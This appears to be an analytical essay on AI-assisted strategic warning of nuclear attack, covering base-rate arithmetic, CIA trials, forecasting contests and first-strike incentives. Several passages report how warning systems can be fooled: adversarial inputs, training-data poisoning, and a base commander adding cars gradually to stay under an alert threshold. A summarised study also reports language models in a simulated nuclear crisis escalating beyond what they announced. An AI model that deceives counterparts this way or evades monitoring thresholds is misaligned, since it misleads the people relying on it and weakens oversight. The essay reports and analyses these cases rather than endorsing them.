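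The secret lists were better evidence than the visible troops because a bluff works only if its target knows about the threat. A bluffer had little reason to compile lists that nobody in Kyiv had heard of. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the troop build-up was equally likely under an invasion and a bluff, but that reports of such lists had a probability of 0.6 under an invasion and 0.05 under a bluff. The build-up would leave the odds of invasion unchanged, while the reports would multiply them by 12. An analyst who had put the chance of invasion at 10 percent would raise it to 57 percent, but one who had started at 1 percent would raise it to only 11 percent.

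The British official described the disagreement in nearly the same terms, saying that the French and Germans began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British began by asking why he wouldn't. The sceptics also had reason to give the reports less weight, because the Americans often concealed the origin of their most sensitive intelligence and some European officials remembered the false claims that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the analyst who started at 1 percent thought error or exaggeration would produce such reports in 20 percent of bluffs, the ratio would fall from 12 to 3 and the final estimate to about 3 percent.

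Some Europeans thought the troops themselves were evidence against a full invasion. A Western service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight, but that was still 4 million people, far too many for the force at the border. Polish intelligence found that the troops in Belarus, who would have to take Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short of fuel, ammunition and training. The Poles concluded that those troops were a diversion from a smaller attack in the east.

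These analysts saw that the plan was bad but wrongly concluded that Putin would not try it, because they assumed he knew what they knew. The Americans and British relied too heavily on Russia's own view of its forces and expected Kyiv to fall quickly. That inflated view was still more useful for predicting the decision to invade, because Putin acted on what he believed about his army.

In December 2021, even the successful intelligence services had no solid evidence that Putin had decided to attack Ukraine, though they had a reasonably clear idea of how Russia might do it. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, recounts that shortly before the invasion American intelligence reported that Russian commanders had received orders to go ahead.

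The case therefore shows that governments can sometimes infer hostile intent months ahead, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so from visible signs. The evidence that distinguished an invasion from a bluff seems to have come mostly from intercepts. The French government was not convinced, and a program that searched only public data, as Rhombus says its software did, would have had less evidence than the French had.

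### Honest witnesses and planted data

Putin hid his plan to invade Ukraine from much of his own government. Dmitry Kozak, his chief negotiator on Ukraine, apparently did not know about it until three days before the invasion. Kozak spoke often to Zelensky's chief of staff, who regarded a full invasion as unthinkable. If Kozak reassured him, Kozak was probably sincere, and a perfect lie detector would have made the deception more convincing by finding him truthful. Software that analysed the Russian foreign minister's speeches would have had the same effect, because according to two Russian sources he did not know the details either.

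Personal meetings misled some leaders and helped others. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, spent six hours with Putin in February 2022 and announced that he had obtained an assurance that there would be no escalation. The previous November, William Burns, the CIA director, had spoken to Putin by telephone and to his security officials in person, and came home convinced that Putin would attack. Burns had already seen the intelligence, which may have shaped his impression as much as the conversations did.

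A genuine message can also look planted. In mid-February Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message from a Chechen commander in Belarus reporting that his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to the Taipei Times reprint, Zelensky saw this evidence but remained unconvinced. His doubt is easier to understand if he thought Russia was bluffing, because Russia might well send such a message for Ukrainians to overhear as part of a bluff.

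AI gives deceivers new methods. Horowitz and colleagues write that an adversary can design false inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or poison the training data so that the system learns incorrectly from the start. In 2019 they wrote that there was no known solution to the false inputs, although training on examples of them helped somewhat.

Simpler deception can also work. Suppose the system watching the missile base with 200 cars, described earlier, sends an alert when the count rises 60 above the average of the previous eight weeks. If the base's commander adds five cars each week, the count stays only about 22 above that average and never sets off the alert. After 14 weeks there are 270 cars, which would have triggered it if the extra cars had all arrived on one day. The commander needs only spare cars and a rough idea of how the system works. Comparing the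 count with last year's would reveal the increase, unless he had built up the number of cars in the same way last year.

### How well language models judge opponents

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether language models can predict what an opponent will do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

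Payne gave each possible move a value on a scale hidden from the models. Major conventional operations counted as 80, nuclear posturing as 175, limited nuclear use as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. He then measured how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
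| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These are fairly good results, though the paper's text says the average errors are for games without a deadline, while its table lists the same figures for all games. An error of 85 points is nearly the distance between conventional operations and nuclear posturing. The scores would also be easier to judge if compared with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. That rule might do well in a slow crisis, but it would fail when a warning mattered.

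The models made some of their worst mistakes when an opponent departed from its earlier behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and the other models learned to expect restraint. When it faced certain defeat at a fixed deadline, it often escalated sharply. In one 12-turn game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory on turn 11. It took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake that a human analyst might also make. It correctly noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but gave that danger too little weight and forecast only another threat.

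The announcements in the game could also mislead. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At middling levels it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its moves, and at high levels in 60 percent. The other models did not adjust, although the pattern was visible in the history they received. GPT-5.2 attributed this pattern to poor self-control, but Claude's written reasoning suggested a deliberate strategy. Payne calls this projection, and it resembles the mirror-imaging of human analysts. However, a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, so the written reasoning is less certain evidence than the record of moves.

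Some moves were unintended. To represent accidents and unauthorised acts, Payne's program occasionally, and at random, replaced a nuclear-level action with a more aggressive one. It told only the side that had made the move, so the opponent could wrongly infer hostile intent. At least one such accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were also built into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other features of those scenarios. A larger problem for strategic warning is that each model had complete information about the moves available to its opponent and a record of the opponent's earlier actions. An intelligence service sees only part of what an adversary has done and may not have imagined what it will do next. The opponents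 were also language models trained on many of the same kinds of text, so a model that can predict another model might be worse at predicting a human, such as a frightened general.

Other experiments also suggest caution. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros published a study of nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, and their scores suffered disastrously. An earlier study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were more aggressive than the experts, changed their answers when the scenario was described differently, and could not represent meaningful differences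 between opponents. A warning system that could not represent those differences would interpret a cautious leader's troop movements in much the same way as a reckless one's.

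## How many attack warnings would be false

Even a system good at inferring hostile intent would give mostly false warnings if attacks were rare enough. The proportion of false warnings depends partly on the system's false alarm rate, the share of months without attack preparations in which it still gives a warning.

### The arithmetic of a rare event

Suppose one nuclear power prepares to attack another in 1 month out of 10,000, and a warning system detects 95 percent of such preparations, with a monthly false alarm rate of 1 percent. A real system that performed this well would be excellent. In 10,000 months, or about 833 years, there would be one month of real preparations, which the system would probably detect, and about 100 false warnings. A warning would therefore be right about 1 time in 106.

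With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 99 percent of the warnings would be false, though a minister who heard the rate might assume that 99 percent were true. Detecting more attacks would barely help, since even a system that caught every attack would be right only 1 time in 101. For half its warnings to be right, the system could give only one false warning in about 880 years.

Designers could make the system stricter. If it gave false warnings in only 0.1 percent of months but missed half of real preparations for an attack, 1 in 21 of its warnings would be correct.

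A warning that is usually false can still be useful. This one would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. At those odds, it makes sense to point a satellite at the place but not to load a bomber. In a month without a warning, the estimated chance would fall to about 1 in 200,000.

In a crisis, an attack is more likely to begin with. The table assumes that the system still detects 95 percent of preparations.

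| Situation | Chance of preparations before the warning | False alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Crisis, same false alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Crisis, more false alarms | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| Crisis, many more false alarms | 1% | 20% | 4.6% |

The false alarm rate would probably rise in a crisis, when a frightened state's precautions can look like an attacker's preparations. In 1,000 crisis months with a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the system would detect nine or ten real preparations for attack and give 198 false warnings. Leaders would probably take these warnings more seriously than warnings in a quiet month, so a false one would do more harm.

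The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in those 77 years none has launched a nuclear first strike on another. That record would have been unlikely if the chance of an attack had been above about 1 in 300 each month, but it fits any lower chance, including zero, reasonably well. At 1 in 300, about a quarter of peacetime warnings would be right. The record also leaves out preparations that a government made and then abandoned, which outsiders may never learn about.

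### Ten signs with one cause

A second warning system of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first system's. If both gave a warning in the same ordinary month, the chance of real preparations would be about 47 percent. But if both used the same satellite images, the second warning might add almost nothing.

Software can greatly overstate the chance of an attack if it treats related signs as independent. The CIA's article on Bayesian analysis gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border, which an analyst might judge twice as likely if war were imminent. Ten independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 1,024 (2¹⁰) and raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 9 percent. If all ten came from one large exercise, and such an exercise was twice as likely before an attack, they would only double the odds, raising the chance to 1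 in 5,000. If they came from three independent causes, each twice as likely before an attack, the chance would be about 1 in 1,250. Software that treated the signs as independent would report about 9 percent in every case.

Weak signs can add up to a false alarm in the same way. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes an analyst who puts the chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria at 10 percent. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst gives such a remark a probability of 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.8 if it isn't, so the estimate rises to 12 percent. That rise is reasonable for one speech, but if nine more ministers made similar remarks that week and the analyst counted each one separately, the estimate would reach 48 percent. CIA coordinators asked analysts to rate only one of any overlapping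 items, but each analyst had to decide which items overlapped.

Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, tried to measure how distinct the signs on the American list were. They asked five people with experience of warning to rate how strongly each of 28 signs pointed towards or against seven explanations, ranging from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A computer then combined the ratings for eight of the signs into composite measures. Two composites together held 76 percent of the information in these ratings and a third held 16 percent, so the eight signs provided roughly as much information as three distinct ones would. Because the analysis used judges' opinions, it does not show how often the signs appeared together in real crises.

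The 28 signs also included both more belligerent Soviet propaganda and a sudden shift to softer themes, which could be an attempt to lull the United States. Almost any marked change of tone might therefore count as a sign.

A longer list would produce more coincidences. Suppose each of the 292 RYAN indicators had a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month for an innocent reason. About three would appear in an average month, and if they were independent, 95 percent of months would have at least one. If they tended to occur together, more months would have none, but in some months one exercise would set off a dozen at once, and those months would look the most like preparations for an attack.

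### What forty quiet years would prove

Engineers usually measure a detection rate by running a system on past cases, but here they have no past cases to test the 95 percent figure. The system would have to detect 59 attacks in a row before its owners could be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 95 percent of attacks.

The false alarm rate is easier to measure, because there are plenty of months without an attack. Suppose the system ran for 40 years, or 480 months, without a false alarm. A system with a true monthly rate of 0.62 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same (0.9938⁴⁸⁰), so this record would show only that the rate was probably below about 0.6 percent. At that rate, a warning in an ordinary month would be right about 1 time in 65. Showing that the rate was low enough for half the warnings to be right would take about 2,600 years without a false alarm.

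Quiet months are also weak evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis. If only 10 of the 480 months were crisis months, a record of no false alarms in those 10 would still be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 26 percent during crises.

Even afterwards, a model's owners might not know whether its warning had been false. The adversary might have been preparing an attack and called it off, perhaps because the warned side dispersed its forces in response. Schweitzer faced this problem with CIA estimates that rose and then fell without any fighting. He argued that a high estimate was not necessarily wrong, since war could have broken out if other factors had coincided. He was right, but one could defend almost any false alarm in the same way.

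Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains how companies use past events to improve AI forecasters. They give a system only the data available at some earlier date, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again. A government could do this with the files from November 1983 and many other tense months, and it would probably find some causes of false alarms. But none of those months ended in a nuclear attack, so a program that never gave a warning would get a perfect score.

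### The CIA's trials with a real crisis

The CIA tried Bayesian warning on an unresolved question in September 1969. Several intelligence officers had warned in August that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. On 30 August, six senior analysts from different offices each estimated the chance of an attack in September. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that two said 20 percent and the others said 25, 35, 40 and 85 percent.

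Each analyst then produced two series of estimates. For one, the analyst gave a new probability every week. For the other, the analysts listed the week's relevant events, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reserves. The organisers merged these into one list of roughly independent items, and each analyst judged how probable each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. From these judgements, the organisers calculated a new estimate with a version of Bayes' rule.

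No attack came, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. The calculated estimates were always lower than the intuitive ones for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85 percent. Fisk acknowledged that the intuitive estimates would have looked better if the Soviet Union had attacked. The trial could not show whether the method was good at telling war from peace or just tended to produce low estimates, which were right that month.

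The result is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. The six starting estimates averaged 37.5 percent, and an estimate of 1 percent made without reading anything would have been more accurate than any of them. Fisk also described the event inconsistently, as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, as a nuclear attack and as a war of any kind. An analyst could reasonably have given these three events quite different probabilities.

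The trial was more useful for recording disagreements. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking. One analyst treated the visit as irrelevant, while another thought it was a strong sign that war would not occur. The trial let an official see which event they disagreed about and by how much, whereas before it such analysts could only accuse each other of ignoring the facts.

In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research used a similar method to report regularly on the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, Sino-Soviet fighting and an Arab-Israeli war. According to Schweitzer, the reports "successfully predicted non-events", usually moving towards a high probability of peace sooner than the analysts' intuition did. He admitted that the method's predictive value was hard to know until one of the wars happened.

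He also found that analysts occasionally adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted. They did this in early reports that showed names beside the estimates, and almost entirely stopped once the calculated estimates were anonymous. The reports took at least three days to produce, which was too slow for a crisis. Modern software could easily fix the delay, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

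### Forecasts of battle deaths

Civil wars and smaller international conflicts are common enough for researchers to test forecasts properly. VIEWS, an early-warning project on political violence, asks competing teams to do this in public. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a competition to predict the number of deaths in armed conflict, in which teams must state how uncertain they are. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the teams had to predict battle deaths in each country for every month from July 2024 to June 2025. They made these forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so they could not adjust their models to fit them.

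The uncertainty matters because an average can hide the risk of a war. One country might have a steady insurgency that kills about 100 people a month. Another might be at peace but have a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill 10,000 people next month. Both countries have about 100 expected deaths next month. Only a forecast that gives the full range of possible outcomes would show the second country's risk of a major war.

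A model can predict deaths well but fail at the hard problem of predicting new wars in peaceful countries. With about 190 countries, a year has some 2,280 country-months. Suppose new wars begin in two of those country-months. A model that repeats last month's number of deaths will miss both, but its average score for the year might still be respectable because it will do well in most of the others, where a war or a peace continues.

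The contest's procedure is easier to apply to strategic warning than its scores are. An intelligence service could record a dated probability of attack before each month began and store it where nobody could alter it. The service would find many false alarms in the record, but it might keep the record for centuries without a real attack.

### Language models in forecasting tournaments

Language models have become much better at general forecasting. In 2023, according to *Foresight Arena*, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a forecaster who answered 50 percent to every yes-or-no question.

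ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with people, later gave more detailed results. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In early results reported in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), used only questions whose answers nobody yet knew, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

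By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from ACLED, a database of political violence, but others cover subjects such as share prices and economic statistics, so a good overall result does not show how well the systems predict violence.

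Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A tougher baseline is the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. ForecastBench gives this price to the AI systems for some questions, so a system could copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site had done worse than the price by 11 August, so most systems would have been more accurate on these questions if they had copied it. None had demonstrably beaten the price after he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

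Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a separate contest between a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. The table shows the bots' scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals |
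|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is close to a tie, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won a different competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September 2026. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to "exhibition results".

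These systems could be useful to a warning centre because they can find base rates quickly and search far more documents than a person could. One of them worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. They could help an analyst find the ordinary explanation for a full car park before a report of it reached a minister.

Their accuracy is less likely to transfer. Typical questions in the spring contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Neither company was trying to deceive forecasters about its plans. Metaculus also told its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". This is sound advice for most questions, but in the month before a surprise attack it would lead a bot to predict another quiet month.

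The scoring would not reveal the problem. If a contest asked every month for 10,000 months whether a nuclear attack was in preparation, and the answer was yes only once, a forecaster who always said zero would have a Brier score of 0.0001. That is far better than the superforecasters' 0.096, because the question is so easy in the other 9,999 months. A forecaster who made perfect use of warnings from the invented system with 95 percent detection could expect almost the same score, about 0.000099, although the first forecaster would never give a warning and the second would.

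A leader who received a warning would also want to know what might happen next, such as whether putting bombers on alert would make an attack more likely. This is a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they were significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had probably improved since, but that top superforecasters were still better.

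## Whether early warning leads to restraint or to a first strike

In 1979 a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, and told him that the Soviet Union had just fired 200 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski had two minutes to check the report and four more to wake the president and get a decision. With a minute left, the aide rang back to say it was a false alarm. Hirsh (2025) tells the story in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a Politico article reprinted on the website Kritik Bakis.

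Advocates of strategic warning want to give leaders days to respond, rather than the minutes Brzezinski had. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the hopeful argument that accurate and timely warning gives leaders time to consider their response carefully. They could send a satellite back over a suspicious base or phone the other government. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that better warning could strengthen deterrence, presumably because an adversary has less to gain from an attack that won't be a surprise.

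But warning before launch also makes a first strike possible. Bombing an enemy's silos achieves little once the missiles are in the air. With several days' warning, a general can argue for destroying them while they are still on the ground.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba while crews were still working on them, which gave John F. Kennedy days to decide how to respond. The New Republic recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others pressed him to bomb the sites, but he chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy. The photographs supported both courses, and Kennedy and his generals disagreed about what each would gain and risk.

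### How much confidence each action needs

Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *p* that an attack is coming. An action brings a benefit *B* if the attack is real and has a cost *C* if it isn't. The action is worth taking when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that starting a nuclear war when no attack was coming would do 100 units of harm. Pre-empting a real attack would not prevent a nuclear war, but it might destroy some of the enemy's missiles and reduce the damage by, say, 20 units. The leader would then need to be 100 ÷ 120, or 83 percent, confident that an attack was coming. If the evidence were the same but, under his military doctrine, striking first was expected to reduce the damage by 80 units, he would need only 100 ÷ 180, or 56 percent.

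All the values in the table are assumptions.

| Action | Benefit if the attack is real | Cost if it isn't | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take more satellite pictures | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Disperse forces | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Sabotage missiles by cyberattack | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Strike first, if doctrine puts the saving at 80 | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| Strike first, if the saving is 20 | 20 | 100 | 83% |

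Warnings from the invented system with a 1 percent false alarm rate were correct about 0.9 percent of the time in an ordinary month and 49 percent of the time in a crisis. On these values, a warning in an ordinary month would justify only taking more pictures. A warning in a crisis would also justify dispersal and sabotage, but not a first strike.

Vague wording could undermine this reasoning. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks an AI system whether the evidence suggests that a nuclear attack is likely. The system takes "likely" to mean a probability above 50 percent and answers yes. If its estimate is 51 percent but the leader takes the answer to mean something closer to 90 percent, the probability he has in mind exceeds even the higher threshold for a first strike.

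The table understates the harm from dispersal because it leaves out the adversary's reaction. Suppose that scattering bombers to other airfields in a quiet month has a 5 percent chance of setting off a war that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm from dispersal then rises from 1 unit to 6, and the confidence needed rises from 3 percent to 17 percent. A state can reduce this added harm by choosing precautions that could not help it attack. For example, moving a deputy leader to a safe place keeps someone alive to give orders but adds no bombers to a first strike. But the KGB's indicators included the movement of leaders, so an anxious adversary might still count it as a sign of attack.

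Time changes the calculation most when a leader can use it to find out more. Suppose he is 60 percent confident that an attack is coming, and expects a first strike to save 80 units if he is right and lose 100 if he is wrong. Striking now has an expected value of (0.6 × 80) − (0.4 × 100), or 8 units. If he could learn the answer by waiting a day, with a 10 percent chance that a real attack would begin first, the expected value of waiting would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 80, or about 43 units. Waiting is much better because it avoids starting a war over a false alarm, and it stays better unless the chance of being too late exceeds about 83 percent.

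This is the best argument that early warning favours restraint, but it assumes that a day of checking would settle the question. Before the invasion of Ukraine, months of further reporting did not persuade the French and German governments that Vladimir Putin meant to attack. If no check is likely to change a leader's mind, he gains nothing by waiting, and the generals who want to strike have a stronger case each day.

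### Soviet pre-emption doctrine and the score of 40

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet military writers consistently claimed that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. In Soviet exercises and classified writings, war in Europe regularly became nuclear when Soviet forces pre-empted a large NATO nuclear strike that was about to begin. The Board thought this doctrine dangerous in a period like the war scare, when a strong misperception could easily lead to an ill-founded reaction.

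In those exercises, however, a conventional war was already under way. A Soviet general who saw NATO preparing nuclear weapons during such a war could reasonably have been very confident that NATO would use them. In November 1983 there was no war, and the same preparations were far more likely to be an exercise. The doctrine lowered the confidence Soviet leaders needed to act, but it gave them no reason to be more confident in peacetime.

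Soviet political leaders also kept strict control over launches. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, publicly asked whether leaders would be able to decide in a crisis, and the Board thought he might have been hinting that the General Staff should receive some authority in advance. With that authority, fewer people would have had to believe a mistaken warning before a launch, but there is no evidence that the General Staff received it.

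The reported plan to attack within a few weeks if the VRYAN score fell below 40 is harder to defend, even on Soviet assumptions. Suppose the weakness behind a score of 39 made an American attack ten times as likely, raising the assumed monthly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of an attack over ten years would then be about 11 percent, far below the 56 percent needed to justify a first strike that saved 80 units.

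Such a strike would have been preventive war, an attack made now for fear of being weaker later. The case for preventive war never depends on seeing the enemy prepare to attack, which is another reason to doubt the report.

### Left of launch and Golden Dome

"Left of launch" means before a missile is launched, as on a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic traces the phrase's first public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. They wanted a more affordable missile defence and listed left-of-launch methods among "non-kinetic" means, which don't physically hit anything. The magazine says the tactic worked against North Korean missile tests during Barack Obama's presidency.

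A US government review five years later went further. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that it had created "a kinetic version of left of launch", amounting to a first-strike capability, by counting attacks on launchers as part of missile defence.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump announced in 2025, has made the question more urgent. The plan combines satellites, interceptor missiles and high-energy weapons. It is expected to cost $185 billion, although some analysts put the figure nearer $3.5 trillion. The government expects a first capability by 2028 and the full system in 2035. Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, told the Washington Examiner that "left of launch counterattacks" would also be a core part of it. The phrase is ambiguous, because a counterattack normally answers an attack. He may have meant strikes on launchers in a war the other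 side had already started, which would need much less confidence in a warning than a peacetime strike.

In a joint statement, Russia and China accused the United States of refusing to recognise the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive strategic weapons, and said the project would encourage new ways of destroying missiles before launch. The two kinds of weapon are hard to separate because a shield that is almost useless against a full attack could make a first strike look survivable. For example, if a country fires 1,000 warheads at an opponent whose shield can stop 80, 920 get through. But if the opponent has already destroyed 900 of the warheads in a first strike, the same shield stops 80 of the remaining 100 and only 20 get through.

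Moscow and Beijing have other motives for complaining, since both would like the United States to spend less on weapons while they modernise their own. The arithmetic behind their complaint is still reasonable. American officials may sincerely regard the shield as defensive, but Chinese planners would have to prepare for what it could do.

The case for acting before launch is strongest against a country with few missiles. If North Korea were preparing to fire ten missiles during a war, destroying eight on the ground might save several cities. Against Russia, the same effort would leave hundreds of warheads for missile defences to stop, and it would give Russian leaders a strong reason to fire them.

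Sabotage by cyberattack seems to let a government act on weaker evidence, because a mistake kills nobody directly. Its threshold in the table is 33 percent, so a government might use it on a warning that was more likely to be false than true. If the other side then discovered in a crisis that someone had tampered with its launch systems, it might conclude that a first strike was about to follow. The harm from a mistake would then be closer to 100 than to 10.

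### Tracking the forces that are meant to survive

John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries that AI could weaken a country's confidence that it can retaliate. In an article for the Arms Control Association, he describes AI that continuously tracks another state's nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. Mobile launchers and submarines are the weapons most likely to survive a first strike, because an attacker doesn't know where they are. If a state believed its adversary could reliably find them, Shanahan argues, its fear of losing them and the adversary's opportunity to destroy them would both increase the incentive to strike first. He thinks the problem would be worse if the tracking fed an automated decision or launch system.

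In the earlier calculation, better tracking increases the tracking state's benefit from a first strike. It also shortens the time the tracked state can safely wait. A government that believes its submarines are safe can respond to a warning by investigating, but if it thinks they might be lost within an hour, it may feel it has to use them.

Software that warns of an attack and software that tracks targets would use much the same data. A program that detects mobile launchers leaving their garrison gives warning, and if it can follow them to their hiding places, it also supplies a list of targets. An outside observer could not easily tell which use the owner intended, so it is hard for a state to reassure others that it wants only warning.

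AI could also help the side that is hiding its weapons. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it could help conceal them, direct their movements and deploy decoys, which would make the weapons more likely to survive and give leaders more time to decide. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help hiding or finding more. A false belief about this might be enough to cause trouble, because outsiders can't observe an AI system's performance the way they can count tanks.

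McDonnell and colleagues also describe how a leader might act too soon even with a good system. Suppose he hears that one nuclear base is under attack, and believes the enemy's AI-guided weapons could disarm him within minutes. He might order a nuclear response before learning whether any others are.

### The claim about India and Pakistan

Rhombus Power, which says it forecast the invasion of Ukraine, also claims to have helped prevent a nuclear crisis. Its officials told Hirsh that they gave India critical help in de-escalating its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. They said the company had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation. If true, this is a real case of AI warning leading to restraint.

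The claim is plausible. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) calls the fighting the two countries' most severe confrontation since their 1971 war and concludes that perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* records that Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. From above, crews preparing such missiles might look much like crews preparing nuclear-armed ones.

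Another alarming sign came on 10 May, when, according to BusinessWorld, Pakistani officials told journalists that their prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign minister later told Reuters that there had been no cause for concern. One reading was that Pakistan had announced the meeting partly to ask other countries, indirectly, to mediate.

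Nobody outside Rhombus appears to have confirmed the company's account. Hirsh does not quote an Indian official on it, and the public does not know what Rhombus sent, when it arrived or whether it changed anyone's decision.

Other explanations for the restraint are better supported. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, also published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Yusuf and Zeb (2026) examine five crises between the two countries that the United States helped to end as a mediator. They find that neither country made a nuclear move in these crises that was truly meant to signal preparations for use. Rhombus may well have been right that the activity was not nuclear, but an analyst who gave that answer in all five crises would also have been right each time.

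AI may also have made the crisis worse. The Tribune (2026) reports a warning from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that AI-generated disinformation affected the conflict, which could have "easily spiralled" into a longer confrontation and possibly a nuclear clash. This disinformation may have alarmed the public even if Rhombus calmed one set of officials.

### Measures that favour restraint

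The simplest safeguard is not to let a score trigger a military alert automatically. A warning would go to a named person, who would have to decide on each action separately and record the reasons. The best feature of the VRYAN model may have been that it apparently had no link to operational plans.

Some leaders might want an automatic link between warning and military response because it frightens opponents. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and various Russian threats to NATO. They found some evidence, though inconsistent, that people consider a nuclear threat more credible if a machine would carry it out. The experiments concerned automated launch, but the same logic could tempt a government to automate its alerts. Automation makes a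 threat more credible only because nobody can stop the machine, so nobody could stop it after a false warning either.

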